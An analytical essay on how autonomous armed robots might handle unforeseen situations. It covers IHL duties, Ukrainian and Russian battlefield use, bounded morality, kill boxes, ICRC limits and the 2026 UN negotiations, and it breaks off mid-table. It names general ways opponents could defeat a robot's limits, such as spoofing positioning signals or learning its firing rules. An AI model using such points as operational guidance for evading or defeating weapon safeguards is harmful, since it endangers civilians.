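# Ethical decision-making for mobile autonomous combat robots in novel situations

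## What is a mobile autonomous combat robot, and how much does one decide today?

A mobile autonomous combat robot is an armed machine that moves itself on land, at sea or in the air, and can select and attack targets without a person's help once someone has switched it on. Armies have long used robots that cannot select and attack targets on their own. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. In their judgement, most military robots of that time were semi-autonomous at best.

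Movement makes the ethical problem harder. A fixed gun covers one piece of ground, which its designers can study beforehand, while a robot that drives through a town will sooner or later meet a situation nobody anticipated. One answer is a scope limit, meaning a restriction on the place, time, target type or task for which the robot may use force. Another is to give the robot a more general ability to evaluate the situations it meets. Some people reject both and would not let the robot make the decision at all. The choice between these positions depends first on what "autonomous" means and on how much the machines now in use decide.

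### Selecting and engaging

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it does, not how sophisticated it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Typically, sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the reading with a target profile that people defined in advance (Outlook India, 2026). Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, said such weapons already exist, Voice of America reported in August 2026. He was more worried about the move towards systems that run on increasingly complex AI, which operators may find harder to understand and predict. Governments were still negotiating possible rules in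 late 2026.

The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, which stay under human control even if software holds their course, and programs that analyse images and recommend strikes, which leave the decision to an officer. Outlook India describes a borderline case, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. The defence ministry said in June 2026 that the drone could carry out much of an interception by itself, but only after an operator had picked the incoming aircraft and given the order to engage. Resistance to jamming is also a poor guide to whether a drone meets the definition, because a drone can navigate without any radio link towards a target that a person selected before launch.

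It helps to consider autonomy separately for each function. Lin and colleagues define it as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". The last phrase matters because a vehicle may drive itself while a soldier decides when to fire.

Military writers often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine can proceed alone while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets without human involvement after activation. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) discusses a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. A commander can switch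 the gun off, which suggests a human on the loop, but the entry classes it as out of the loop because the gun both selects and engages targets for as long as it is on. The same entry describes a rifle that times its own shot but cannot fire until a person has chosen the target. It classes the rifle as on the loop, though many would call it in the loop. Outlook India rightly warns that these are not agreed legal categories. For any particular weapon, it is more informative to know which step a person performed and when that person could last have changed the outcome.

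Designers commonly divide a robot's control software into three layers that run at different speeds. The reactive layer connects sensors to motors almost directly and handles tasks that need adjustment many times a second, such as braking before a ditch or holding a turret steady on rough ground. Above it, a supervisory layer selects which of these behaviours to run, checks whether they are working and switches to another when one fails, for instance when the radio link drops. The deliberative layer keeps a model of the surroundings and the mission, and plans over seconds or minutes. Any of the three layers can make the decision to fire. The sentry gun fires almost by reflex, which leaves no time to take into account details such as a limp in the person ahead.

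### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, and it binds the people who use them. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires that the person be treated as one. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage.

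Precautions in attack are required before and during a strike. Those who plan or decide on the strike must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. This duty continues after a commander signs the order, which is a problem if nobody can recall the weapon.

The law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". A person is *hors de combat* if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

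Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when and how its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law (a commander can require permission from headquarters before anyone fires near a hospital), but they cannot allow what the law forbids. Lin and colleagues use both the laws of war and the rules of engagement as the standard for a military robot. Their goal is a robot that behaves unlawfully less often than human soldiers do, not an infallible one. They call this a low standard, though a profoundly important one, and concede that programming a robot to comply may be less straightforward than it first appears.

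### Novel situations and the bridge case

A novel situation is one that the designers and commanders did not analyse before they deployed the robot, even if it is an ordinary one. There are at least three kinds of novelty, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes the input is unlike anything in the software's training data, such as when smoke drifts across a thermal camera or a crew welds a cage of scrap metal over a truck. The software may then misidentify what is there, possibly with high confidence. More varied training data and better sensors help.

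In other cases the software identifies every object correctly, but their meaning has changed. A rifle usually marks a fighter, but a deserter may carry one over his head to hand it in. Training the software on more pictures of rifles will not help it distinguish the two.

Finally, the robot might have two orders that it cannot both obey, or no order that applies, even if it perceives the scene accurately and correctly interprets what the people in it are doing.

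An invented example, the bridge case, contains all three. An armed ground robot guards a bridge inside an area that commanders have declared free of civilians for six hours. In the fourth hour, three people approach. One has a rifle on his back and is supporting a wounded man. The third is waving a shirt.

The smallest problem is perceptual. One person half carrying another makes an unusual outline, which a detector might count as a single person. A more serious problem is that the meaning of the scene has changed. The rifle is on the man's back and his hands are full. The shirt may signal surrender, a plea for help or a warning about something on the road, and it is unclear whether the man waving it does so on behalf of all three people.

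The rules do not settle several parts of this case. The declaration that no civilians are present may be wrong, and an order that assumes it is true may not cover that possibility. If the wounded man can no longer defend himself, he is protected whether he is a soldier or a civilian. If the man supporting him is an enemy soldier who has not surrendered, he remains a lawful target even while he helps a comrade, unless he is a medic. Medics may carry a light weapon for defence without losing protection. A burst aimed at the supporting man would probably hit the wounded man as well, and lawyers disagree on whether wounded soldiers count in the proportionality test, since the text refers to civilians. If all three want to surrender, the robot cannot search them, guard them or dress a wound.

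### Ukraine's ground robots

Soldiers have already surrendered to a robot controlled by a human. By its own account, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent four ground vehicles, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives, against a Russian position in the summer of 2025 after infantry had twice failed to take it. The first vehicle blew up the entrance. The second drove up to the bunker and stopped, and the soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, which carries reporting by the news agency AFP, quotes the brigade's statement.

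The brigade published this story in April 2026, two days after President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, with no Ukrainian losses. He gave few details and, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, did not specify the operation. The article mentioned one by a different unit, the Khartiya brigade of the National Guard. Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak told The Moscow Times, in *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), that it was "probably the capture of a small, secondary position".

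If the brigade has identified the right operation, the capture was months old when Zelensky announced it, and it involved little or no machine judgement. The brigade describes the vehicles as remotely controlled. Presumably somebody watching a video feed handled the novel part of the situation, reading the cardboard and deciding not to set off the second charge.

Ground robots have since become ordinary equipment. Zelensky said in April that they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts the figure for August 2026 alone above 25,000. These totals include supply runs and the evacuation of the wounded, and Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that ground robots are used on a much larger scale for logistics than for assaults.

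Armed ground robots do fight, however. In April a source in NC-13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot company, told AFP that the company had carried out more than 100 attacks and that it sent five or six explosive vehicles, along with armed ones, on a full assault. Defence24 reports that during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive around the eastern town of Lyman in autumn 2026, operators used robots with paired grenade launchers to shell Russian positions, then detonated the robots inside the fortifications. Ryan (2026), a military analyst who has followed ground robots since 2018, writes that robots were also used for reconnaissance, minelaying, deception and electronic warfare in that operation. In an earlier battle, near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukraine used dozens of ground vehicles and small attack drones, and Ryan says the ground vehicles needed human operators.

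The largest reported assault is also the least certain. Russian channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyman in late October 2026, most carrying anti-tank launchers and eight carrying explosive charges, and that Russian drones stopped them. Defence24 found no Ukrainian confirmation as of 6 November and noted that the role of infantry and aerial drones was unclear. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), presented the attack as history's first assault by robots alone, though in its account people controlled the machines remotely.

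According to the defence ministry, as reported in Фокус's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), a typical system consists of a vehicle, a ground control station, a signal relay and communications gear. The operator sees the ground through a low camera, and a reconnaissance drone supplies the view from above. 24 Канал mentions robots that heavy drones set down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and that then move autonomously towards assigned targets. This autonomy is limited to driving, and none of these accounts describes a ground robot that chose whom to attack.

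The pressure to change that comes largely from unreliable radio links. Hills and vegetation weaken signals close to the ground, and the enemy jams what remains. 24 Канал names jamming as the main obstacle to larger attacks and suggests either controlling the robots through a fibre-optic cable or using some AI on board. The cable keeps a person in charge, but on-board AI may not.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

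Russia has reportedly gone further in the air. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that on-board AI alone had guided one of the drones. It was a Molniya, which CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites as an example of a weapon that began with civilian engineers and volunteers. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia was deploying the Molniya's autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

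The physical evidence is fairly solid. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the New York Times's findings, reports that Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to detonate. Inside each, the reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian investigators said that the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

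A missing antenna implies that nobody was steering by radio, but it doesn't show who selected the target, because a cruise missile can also fly without a pilot to a point that someone chose in advance. The claim that software selected the target depends on what the experts found in the drone's computer. They said that it was unencrypted, that it held terrain images for navigation, and that they could tell from the code which kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. This is much better evidence than the antenna, but it is one belligerent's reading of captured code, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

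The investigators infer from these findings that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that on the approach the software picks an object there that it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article, so readers can connect it to the two photographed machines only through the officials' testimony and the similarity of the drones. That connection is plausible, but what the fatal drone selected in its last seconds is still an inference.

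Some retellings are also unclear about what the drone hit. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded there, without reaching the object its software had selected. On this account, the location of the blast was partly the result of a flight failure.

If the reconstruction is right, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, since no person picked the specific object. But it chose only among the objects at a site that a person had already selected, and the human decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city raises legal problems of its own. The drone's choice goes slightly beyond common practice. Meduza notes that, until now, both armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it. Nothing in the published findings indicates that the software could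 detect bystanders or call off the attack because of them.

Other systems may leave more to software. According to CSIS, Ukrainian analysts found no components for operator control in another Russian drone, the V2U, and observers inferred from its behaviour that it selected targets independently. Because this is an inference, it is hard to know how wide the drone's choice was. The experts whom Semafor cites in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe that the July deaths were the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop, though not necessarily the first in the world. According to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. As of late August, no deaths had been reported from attacks by these systems.

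## How do bounded morality and kill boxes narrow a robot's choices?

A scope limit reduces the situations a robot can meet to a set small enough for its designers to decide the right response to each one in advance. Suppose six yes-or-no facts matter about each person the robot sees: whether he is a civilian, is armed, is wounded, is approaching, is signalling, and has his hands free. These facts can combine in 64 ways for one person and 262,144 ways for three. Designers would group the combinations under rules, but the rules would still have to give an acceptable answer in every case. If a commander can guarantee that the area contains no civilians, one fact drops out for each person, and the total for three people falls to 32,768. If the robot may fire only at vehicles, the designers need to consider people only as bystanders.

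Allowing the robot to fire only at vehicles restricts what it may do, while declaring the area free of civilians has it act on an assumption that it has not checked by observation and that may be false. Practical schemes usually combine restrictions with assumptions, so it helps to ask how much each limit depends on an assumption being true.

### Bounded morality

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a prominent defender of the idea that a robot could behave well in war if its missions were narrow enough. By bounded morality, Arkin (2015) means that a robot meets moral standards in the kinds of situation its designers built it to handle, which for him are particular missions on the battlefield. He takes the idea from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into software, and cites a 2006 article by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva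 Smit. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he credits Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* and describes the conditions for bounded morality as narrow and highly situation-specific.

Arkin's argument depends on his standard, which Lin and colleagues adopted, that a robot need only do better than human soldiers, whose record he considers dismal. He argues that engineers can meet this standard without reproducing the full moral faculties of a human being. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, and fear and anger won't distort its reading of the scene. Arkin thinks these advantages could outweigh its poorer understanding within a narrow mission.

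Arkin's examples of room clearing, countersniper operations and perimeter protection in a demilitarised zone narrow a robot's choices to different degrees. In countersniper work, the enemy has usually identified himself by shooting, and sensors can trace the shot to a window or rooftop, although someone else may be standing there by the time the robot fires back. Perimeter protection relies on a line on the ground and an understanding of who may cross it. Room clearing differs because the people behind the door could be anyone, including a family hiding from the fighting. The space is small and the task takes minutes, which limits where and for how long the robot acts, but it must still tell combatants from civilians, the hardest part of distinction.

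Arkin seems aware that the mission alone is not enough, because he adds restrictions. He would use the robots in high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He wants them to work alongside soldiers, and he wants a person to be able to override them while they operate. He also supports a moratorium on deployment until research shows whether the humanitarian benefits are real.

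Arkin says that profound technical challenges remain, including telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are *hors de combat*. A wounded or surrendering soldier can turn up in any of his three missions, so bounded morality reduces the need to recognise such people but does not remove it. Arkin's software design, the ethical governor, is meant to check each proposed use of force against the rules that still apply.

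### Operational morality

Lin and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective, and they too credit Wallach and Allen's book for much of their discussion of how to program morality.

Lin and colleagues call a robot operationally moral if it works in a context so limited that its designers can identify all the options it will encounter and program the appropriate responses. People, not the robot, evaluate the consequences of its actions beforehand and decide which rules apply and which should prevail when two conflict. Its designers and those who chose to deploy it fully control its conduct. Functional morality would give the robot itself some capacity to assess moral considerations, and Lin and colleagues expected sophisticated robots to need it eventually.

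They set general ethics aside for the near term because, in 2008, a general-purpose or even multi-purpose autonomous robot looked much more distant than one built for a specific military task. A broad theory of ethics was therefore "not immediately urgent", and programming the basic rules relevant to the task would be enough at first. They thought this would be easier, at least in theory, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement were already written down.

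This forecast about which machines would come first was reasonable for decisions to fire, but it underestimated how quickly armies would find new uses for the same kinds of vehicle. Ukraine's ground robots already serve several purposes, though people still control them.

Lin and colleagues list border patrols and the patrolling of urban areas as specific tasks, alongside a carefully circumscribed battlefield. But a robot patrolling a city street can encounter nearly every kind of person and object found in a war. Assigning a robot a single task therefore does not guarantee that it will face few kinds of situations, so the limit has to apply to what the robot can encounter.

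Systems that defend ships come closer to the ideal. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can search for, detect, track and fire at targets on its own, and its usual target is a missile flying fast towards the ship. Few civilian objects look like that on radar. Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025), a summary of a report that calls for a treaty, acknowledges that existing weapons with some autonomy have been limited in their targets, duration, area and environment. The organisation is concerned about weapons that would operate outside those limits.

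### What a kill box permits

A kill box is a defined area of ground and the airspace above it. Commanders use it to let aircraft, and sometimes artillery, attack surface targets without interfering with each other. US joint doctrine classes it as a permissive measure because aircrews inside an active kill box may strike without checking each attack with the headquarters that established it, and without a controller on the ground directing them onto the target.

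The doctrine defines two types of kill box, blue and purple. A blue kill box allows attacks from the air and normally keeps artillery shells out of that airspace. A purple one also allows artillery fire from the surface, so planners have to separate shells from aircraft, for instance by height or time.

The commander whom the strikes support, usually the head of the land or maritime forces, sets up the box after consulting the other headquarters it affects. The commander sets its boundaries and active hours, and can close it early. Planners often draw the boxes on a standard grid whose largest cells span half a degree of latitude (about 55 kilometres) and half a degree of longitude. They can divide a cell into quarters, and each quarter into nine areas.

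Under the doctrine, clearance to attack in a kill box settles coordination between friendly forces but does not change the status of the people inside. The box is therefore not the free-fire zone that many people assume, where anyone present is a legitimate target. Crews must still positively identify a target as hostile, follow the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and avoid sites on the no-strike list. The law would require much of this anyway, since a commander cannot cancel a civilian's protection by designating an area as a kill box.

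In the 1991 Gulf War, kill boxes limited where pilots could attack, but someone still had to find and identify the targets. The US Air Force divided Kuwait and southern Iraq into these boxes and sent experienced F-16 pilots, known as killer scouts, back to the same ones day after day. The scouts learned the terrain, found Iraqi vehicles and directed other aircraft to them.

This misunderstanding has a precedent in the Vietnam War. American and South Vietnamese forces declared free-fire zones after warning or removing the inhabitants, and some troops then treated everyone who stayed as an enemy. US doctrine still includes a "free-fire area", into which any weapon may fire without further clearance from the headquarters that established it. This too is a rule about coordination, but soldiers, or the people who program a robot, may mistake it for permission to fire without identifying the target.

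A kill box therefore narrows an autonomous robot's choices less than its name implies. It fixes the place and time, and it may keep friendly troops out of the way. But the doctrine relies on a crew to identify the target, so a robot that replaces the crew must do this itself. The order in the bridge case narrows the choices further than a kill box because the commanders have also declared that no civilians are present.

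### The sentry gun in Korea

A fixed gun is the clearest example of a limit that replaces judgement. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a sentry robot for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It had a machine gun and day and night cameras, and could challenge approaching people for a password. Nobody was allowed to enter the ground it watched, so its developers could treat anyone who appeared there as an enemy.

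That presumption removes almost all of the need to distinguish combatants from civilians, such as an infantryman from a farmer, which is very difficult for software. The software still has to tell a person from a deer or a moving branch and establish that the person is inside the line, but engineers knew how to attempt this in 2006. Since the gun doesn't move, they could also survey the ground it covered and adjust the sensors to it.

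The same machine would be much harder to program for a place where most of the people it meets have a right to be. Lin and colleagues imagine an armed robot guard at a factory or government building that asks visitors who they are and checks their identification. Its designers would have to decide when it may use lethal force and what should happen if it confuses two people. Lin and colleagues describe these as difficult ethical questions even for an apparently simple task. In Korea, the army settled the question of lethal force in advance by controlling who could enter.

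Even there, the developers seem to have wanted an exception. According to published descriptions, the gun could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender and hold its fire. Defectors sometimes cross the zone on foot, so the presumption that everyone in it is hostile was never fully reliable.

Accounts also conflict on whether the gun could fire without a human decision. Early press reports described an automatic mode in which it could fire by itself, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically at what it detected. If he was right, a soldier made the final decision, and the gun did not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The example shows how far a presumption can simplify the task, but it is poor evidence that the simplified decision was safe to automate.

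### The Red Cross limits

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed writing scope limits into international law. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow all other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, how long, how widely and how intensively they operate, and the situations in which a force may use them.

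The rule on targets relies on a legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A bridge usually falls in the second group. It becomes a military objective when an army needs to cross it and may stop being one a day later. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape and heat, but a bridge's appearance doesn't show its current military value. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would keep them away from targets whose status depends on context. In a working paper for the negotiations in Geneva, it renewed this proposal along with the ban on targeting humans directly (ICRC, 2026).

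The limits on time and area help a commander judge whether a particular attack is lawful, as he must. He can do so only if he can foresee roughly what the weapon will meet, and his judgement at launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels.

Several of the same limits appear in the *Rolling text* (2025), an official negotiating draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS).

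| What the limit restricts | ICRC position of 2021 | Experts' draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, and no people | Limit the types of target, and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration | Limit it | Limit it |
| Area | Limit it | Limit it, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |
| Scale | Limit it | Limit the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously |
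| Situation | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | No separate limit, but the perimeter and the restriction on targets serve to reduce civilian harm |
| Human intervention | Effective supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself |

The draft is weaker than the table may suggest, because its list of limits begins with "should" and it does not specify whether a soldier counts as a military object. A firmer rule in the draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. States that accept this rule would find it hard to comply without limits on area and time. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including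 through learning during the mission.

### The 2026 negotiations

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to establish the expert group. By 2023 the experts had agreed in principle that states should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation.

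On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The elements include a characterisation of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law to them, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result to diplomats the following week. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial automatic transcript.

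In den Bosch told the experts, according to a United Nations transcript of their last day, that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. He distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have identified from a category of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category still counts as autonomous. On this reading, a scope limit regulates autonomy without removing it, so an order to attack tanks inside a box would leave the robot an autonomous weapon, however small the box. An order to attack one identified column of tanks apparently would not.

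Several governments and campaigners were disappointed by the text. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the legal basis from all international law to international humanitarian law. The December draft contains the clauses on ethics and on design and development, which confirms those two deletions. In the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations, which he did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

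The most serious reported deletion is less certain. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with the words "predictable" and "reliable". UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) relies on the same report, so it adds no independent support. Human Rights Watch confirms the loss of predictability and reliability but does not mention target review. The December draft contains neither word and no explicit duty to verify each target, so if the Post is right, negotiators presumably added these safeguards in 2026 and later removed them. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement,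 but without a duty to review each target, states can more easily argue that setting the parameters beforehand is enough.

Russia gave its reasons at the September preparatory meeting. Its delegate said that existing humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing case for further precautionary restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce the negative effects of their use. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. American diplomats had made a related argument six years earlier in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), saying that states could use the technology to uphold compliance with humanitarian law and that taking such opportunities could matter as much as addressing the risks.

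Turkey's delegate told the experts that the text should not create obligations beyond existing law, particularly for countries that, like Turkey, have not joined the First Additional Protocol. Turkey did not want references to human control to require a person to control the weapon directly and constantly through every phase of use. It also wanted to protect research and industry, and opposed any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

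Austria replied that the law needs to be clearer because states will otherwise interpret it in many different ways. It wanted a protocol to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable weapons, and said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disagreements. This is a good answer to Russia's claim that existing law applies. Both governments accept that it does, but they disagree about whether each state may decide for itself what the law requires of a machine. Britain and China were less committal, but welcomed the September report and asked for a next mandate that everyone, or nearly everyone, could accept.

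Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the convention's members (70). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Before the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the convention's members begin negotiations.

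The conference ended early on 21 November without granting the mandate. Delegations agreed instead that the experts would continue their work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", while WAMC gives it as "elaborate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

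Much of the dispute concerns whether limits should be binding and who should decide how strict they are. For now, as Anews notes, no protocol specifically covers autonomous weapons, so a commander who deploys one in 2027 will have to rely on general law alone to decide how small the area or how short the mission must be.

### Why commanders might prefer a simple limit

The case for scope limits is strongest when they are very simple. A robot can compare its position with a boundary, read a clock and count its shots far more reliably than it can judge whether a person waving a shirt is surrendering. Engineers can build these checks separately from the software that recognises targets, so that an error in one need not disable the other. The designers don't have to choose a moral theory, and the officer who uses the robot can understand the limits without knowing how the robot's neural network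 works.

Other people can also check whether a robot obeys a kill box. Before deployment, testers can drive the robot up to the boundary repeatedly and see whether the weapon locks. Afterwards, an investigator can compare the robot's log with the order to see whether it fired outside its area or after its time had run out. A robot's judgement that an attack was proportionate is much harder to check, because experts may disagree about the right answer. Checking that the robot obeyed its limits doesn't show whether the commander chose sensible ones.

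This division of work is also an advantage. The commander decides where the robot goes, what it may attack and for how long, and he knows things about the operation that the robot does not. If he approves a four-hour mission against armoured vehicles on one road, his name is on an order that sets those limits. But if he approves an open-ended mission against "hostile forces", he leaves much of the decision to the robot, even if the decision is formally his.

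In the bridge case, a robot under the kind of limit the ICRC proposes would do better than many sophisticated systems. If it could fire only at military vehicles, it would leave the three people alone without having to determine whether the shirt meant surrender, whether the wounded man was a soldier, or whether the declaration about civilians was true. But it would also leave an infantry squad alone, so the commander would need soldiers nearby to defend the bridge against one.

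## Why do these limits fail when the robot moves and the situation changes?

A commander sets a scope limit in advance, using the facts he has at the time. If those facts have changed by the time the robot fires, it can obey the limit exactly and still kill the wrong people, and movement adds to this risk.

Lin and colleagues accepted limiting robots to narrow tasks in the near term, but they did not expect this to be enough for many robots. Robots were gaining autonomy, and their software was becoming so complex that engineers could not predict how it would respond to new inputs. The researchers also expected robots to meet influences that designers had not anticipated, because the surroundings were complicated or because armies would use the robots for jobs they were not designed to do.

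### How a limit breaks down

Protected people may enter the area. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot that starts an automatic firing sequence, after which a noncombatant wanders into the line of fire. They use the example to argue against a rule that forbids a robot to harm people but does not require it to prevent harm, because such a rule would not require the robot to stop. A declaration that an area is empty has the same problem. A robot that relies on the declaration throughout the mission will miss a family that comes back for its animals. To keep checking, the robot would have to recognise civilians, which the declaration was supposed to make unnecessary.

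The robot may also leave its permitted area. National borders are "not painted on the ground", as Lin and colleagues put it, so a robot aircraft has to rely on stored maps and satellite positioning, either of which may be wrong. An enemy who broadcasts false positioning signals could make a robot calculate that it is inside its permitted area while it drives through a village outside it, and its log would show no violation. Pursuit is a problem even when the robot knows exactly where the boundary is. If it must always stop there, anyone can escape by crossing, but letting it continue when chasing an enemy allows the enemy to choose where it goes.

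A robot's task can change while the robot stays in place. Suppose a robot is guarding a road against vehicles when its unit starts using the road to evacuate the wounded. Its firing rules still fit the old job, and somebody has to remember to change them.

Opponents can learn a limit by watching the robot. If it fires only at military vehicles, infantry can cross on foot or in a farm truck. If it never shoots beyond a certain ditch, a mortar crew can set up on the far side. These examples are hypothetical, but simple countermeasures to automatic recognition are well known. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that calls for a ban on such weapons, points out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

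The assumption behind a limit can become false while the limit is still in force. A person walking at four kilometres an hour covers 24 kilometres in six hours, so to be sure that an area will stay free of civilians for that long, commanders would need to know about everyone within 24 kilometres or control the roads. The robot can tell from its clock when the order ends, but not whether the order still fits the facts.

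All these failures would matter less if the robot could detect that it was outside its limits. It can usually do this for position and time, but for most other conditions it needs some of the judgement that the limit was meant to replace. *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database and attacks if the radar is not a friendly one. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a hospital. The article adds that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition algorithm, because the 1977 Protocol essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants.

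The bridge case contains most of these failures. At least one person who may be protected has entered the area, and the declaration about civilians may have expired even though the order has two hours left. The task has also changed from keeping enemies off a bridge to dealing with people who may want to surrender. The robot is still in its area, but it would face the pursuit problem if the three turned and ran. They may also have learned that the robot holds fire when someone waves a shirt, and be using this to get close. The robot cannot determine from its orders which of these has happened.

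### How often a roaming robot meets the unforeseen

A simple model shows why movement matters so much. Suppose unforeseen situations arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of meeting none in *T* hours is *e* to the power of −*rT*, so the chance of meeting at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−rT)

The rates in this table are invented. On average, a fixed post meets an unforeseen situation once every 1,000 hours, and a roaming robot meets one every 20 hours.

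| | Rate per hour (invented) | Chance of at least one in 6 hours | Chance of at least one in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
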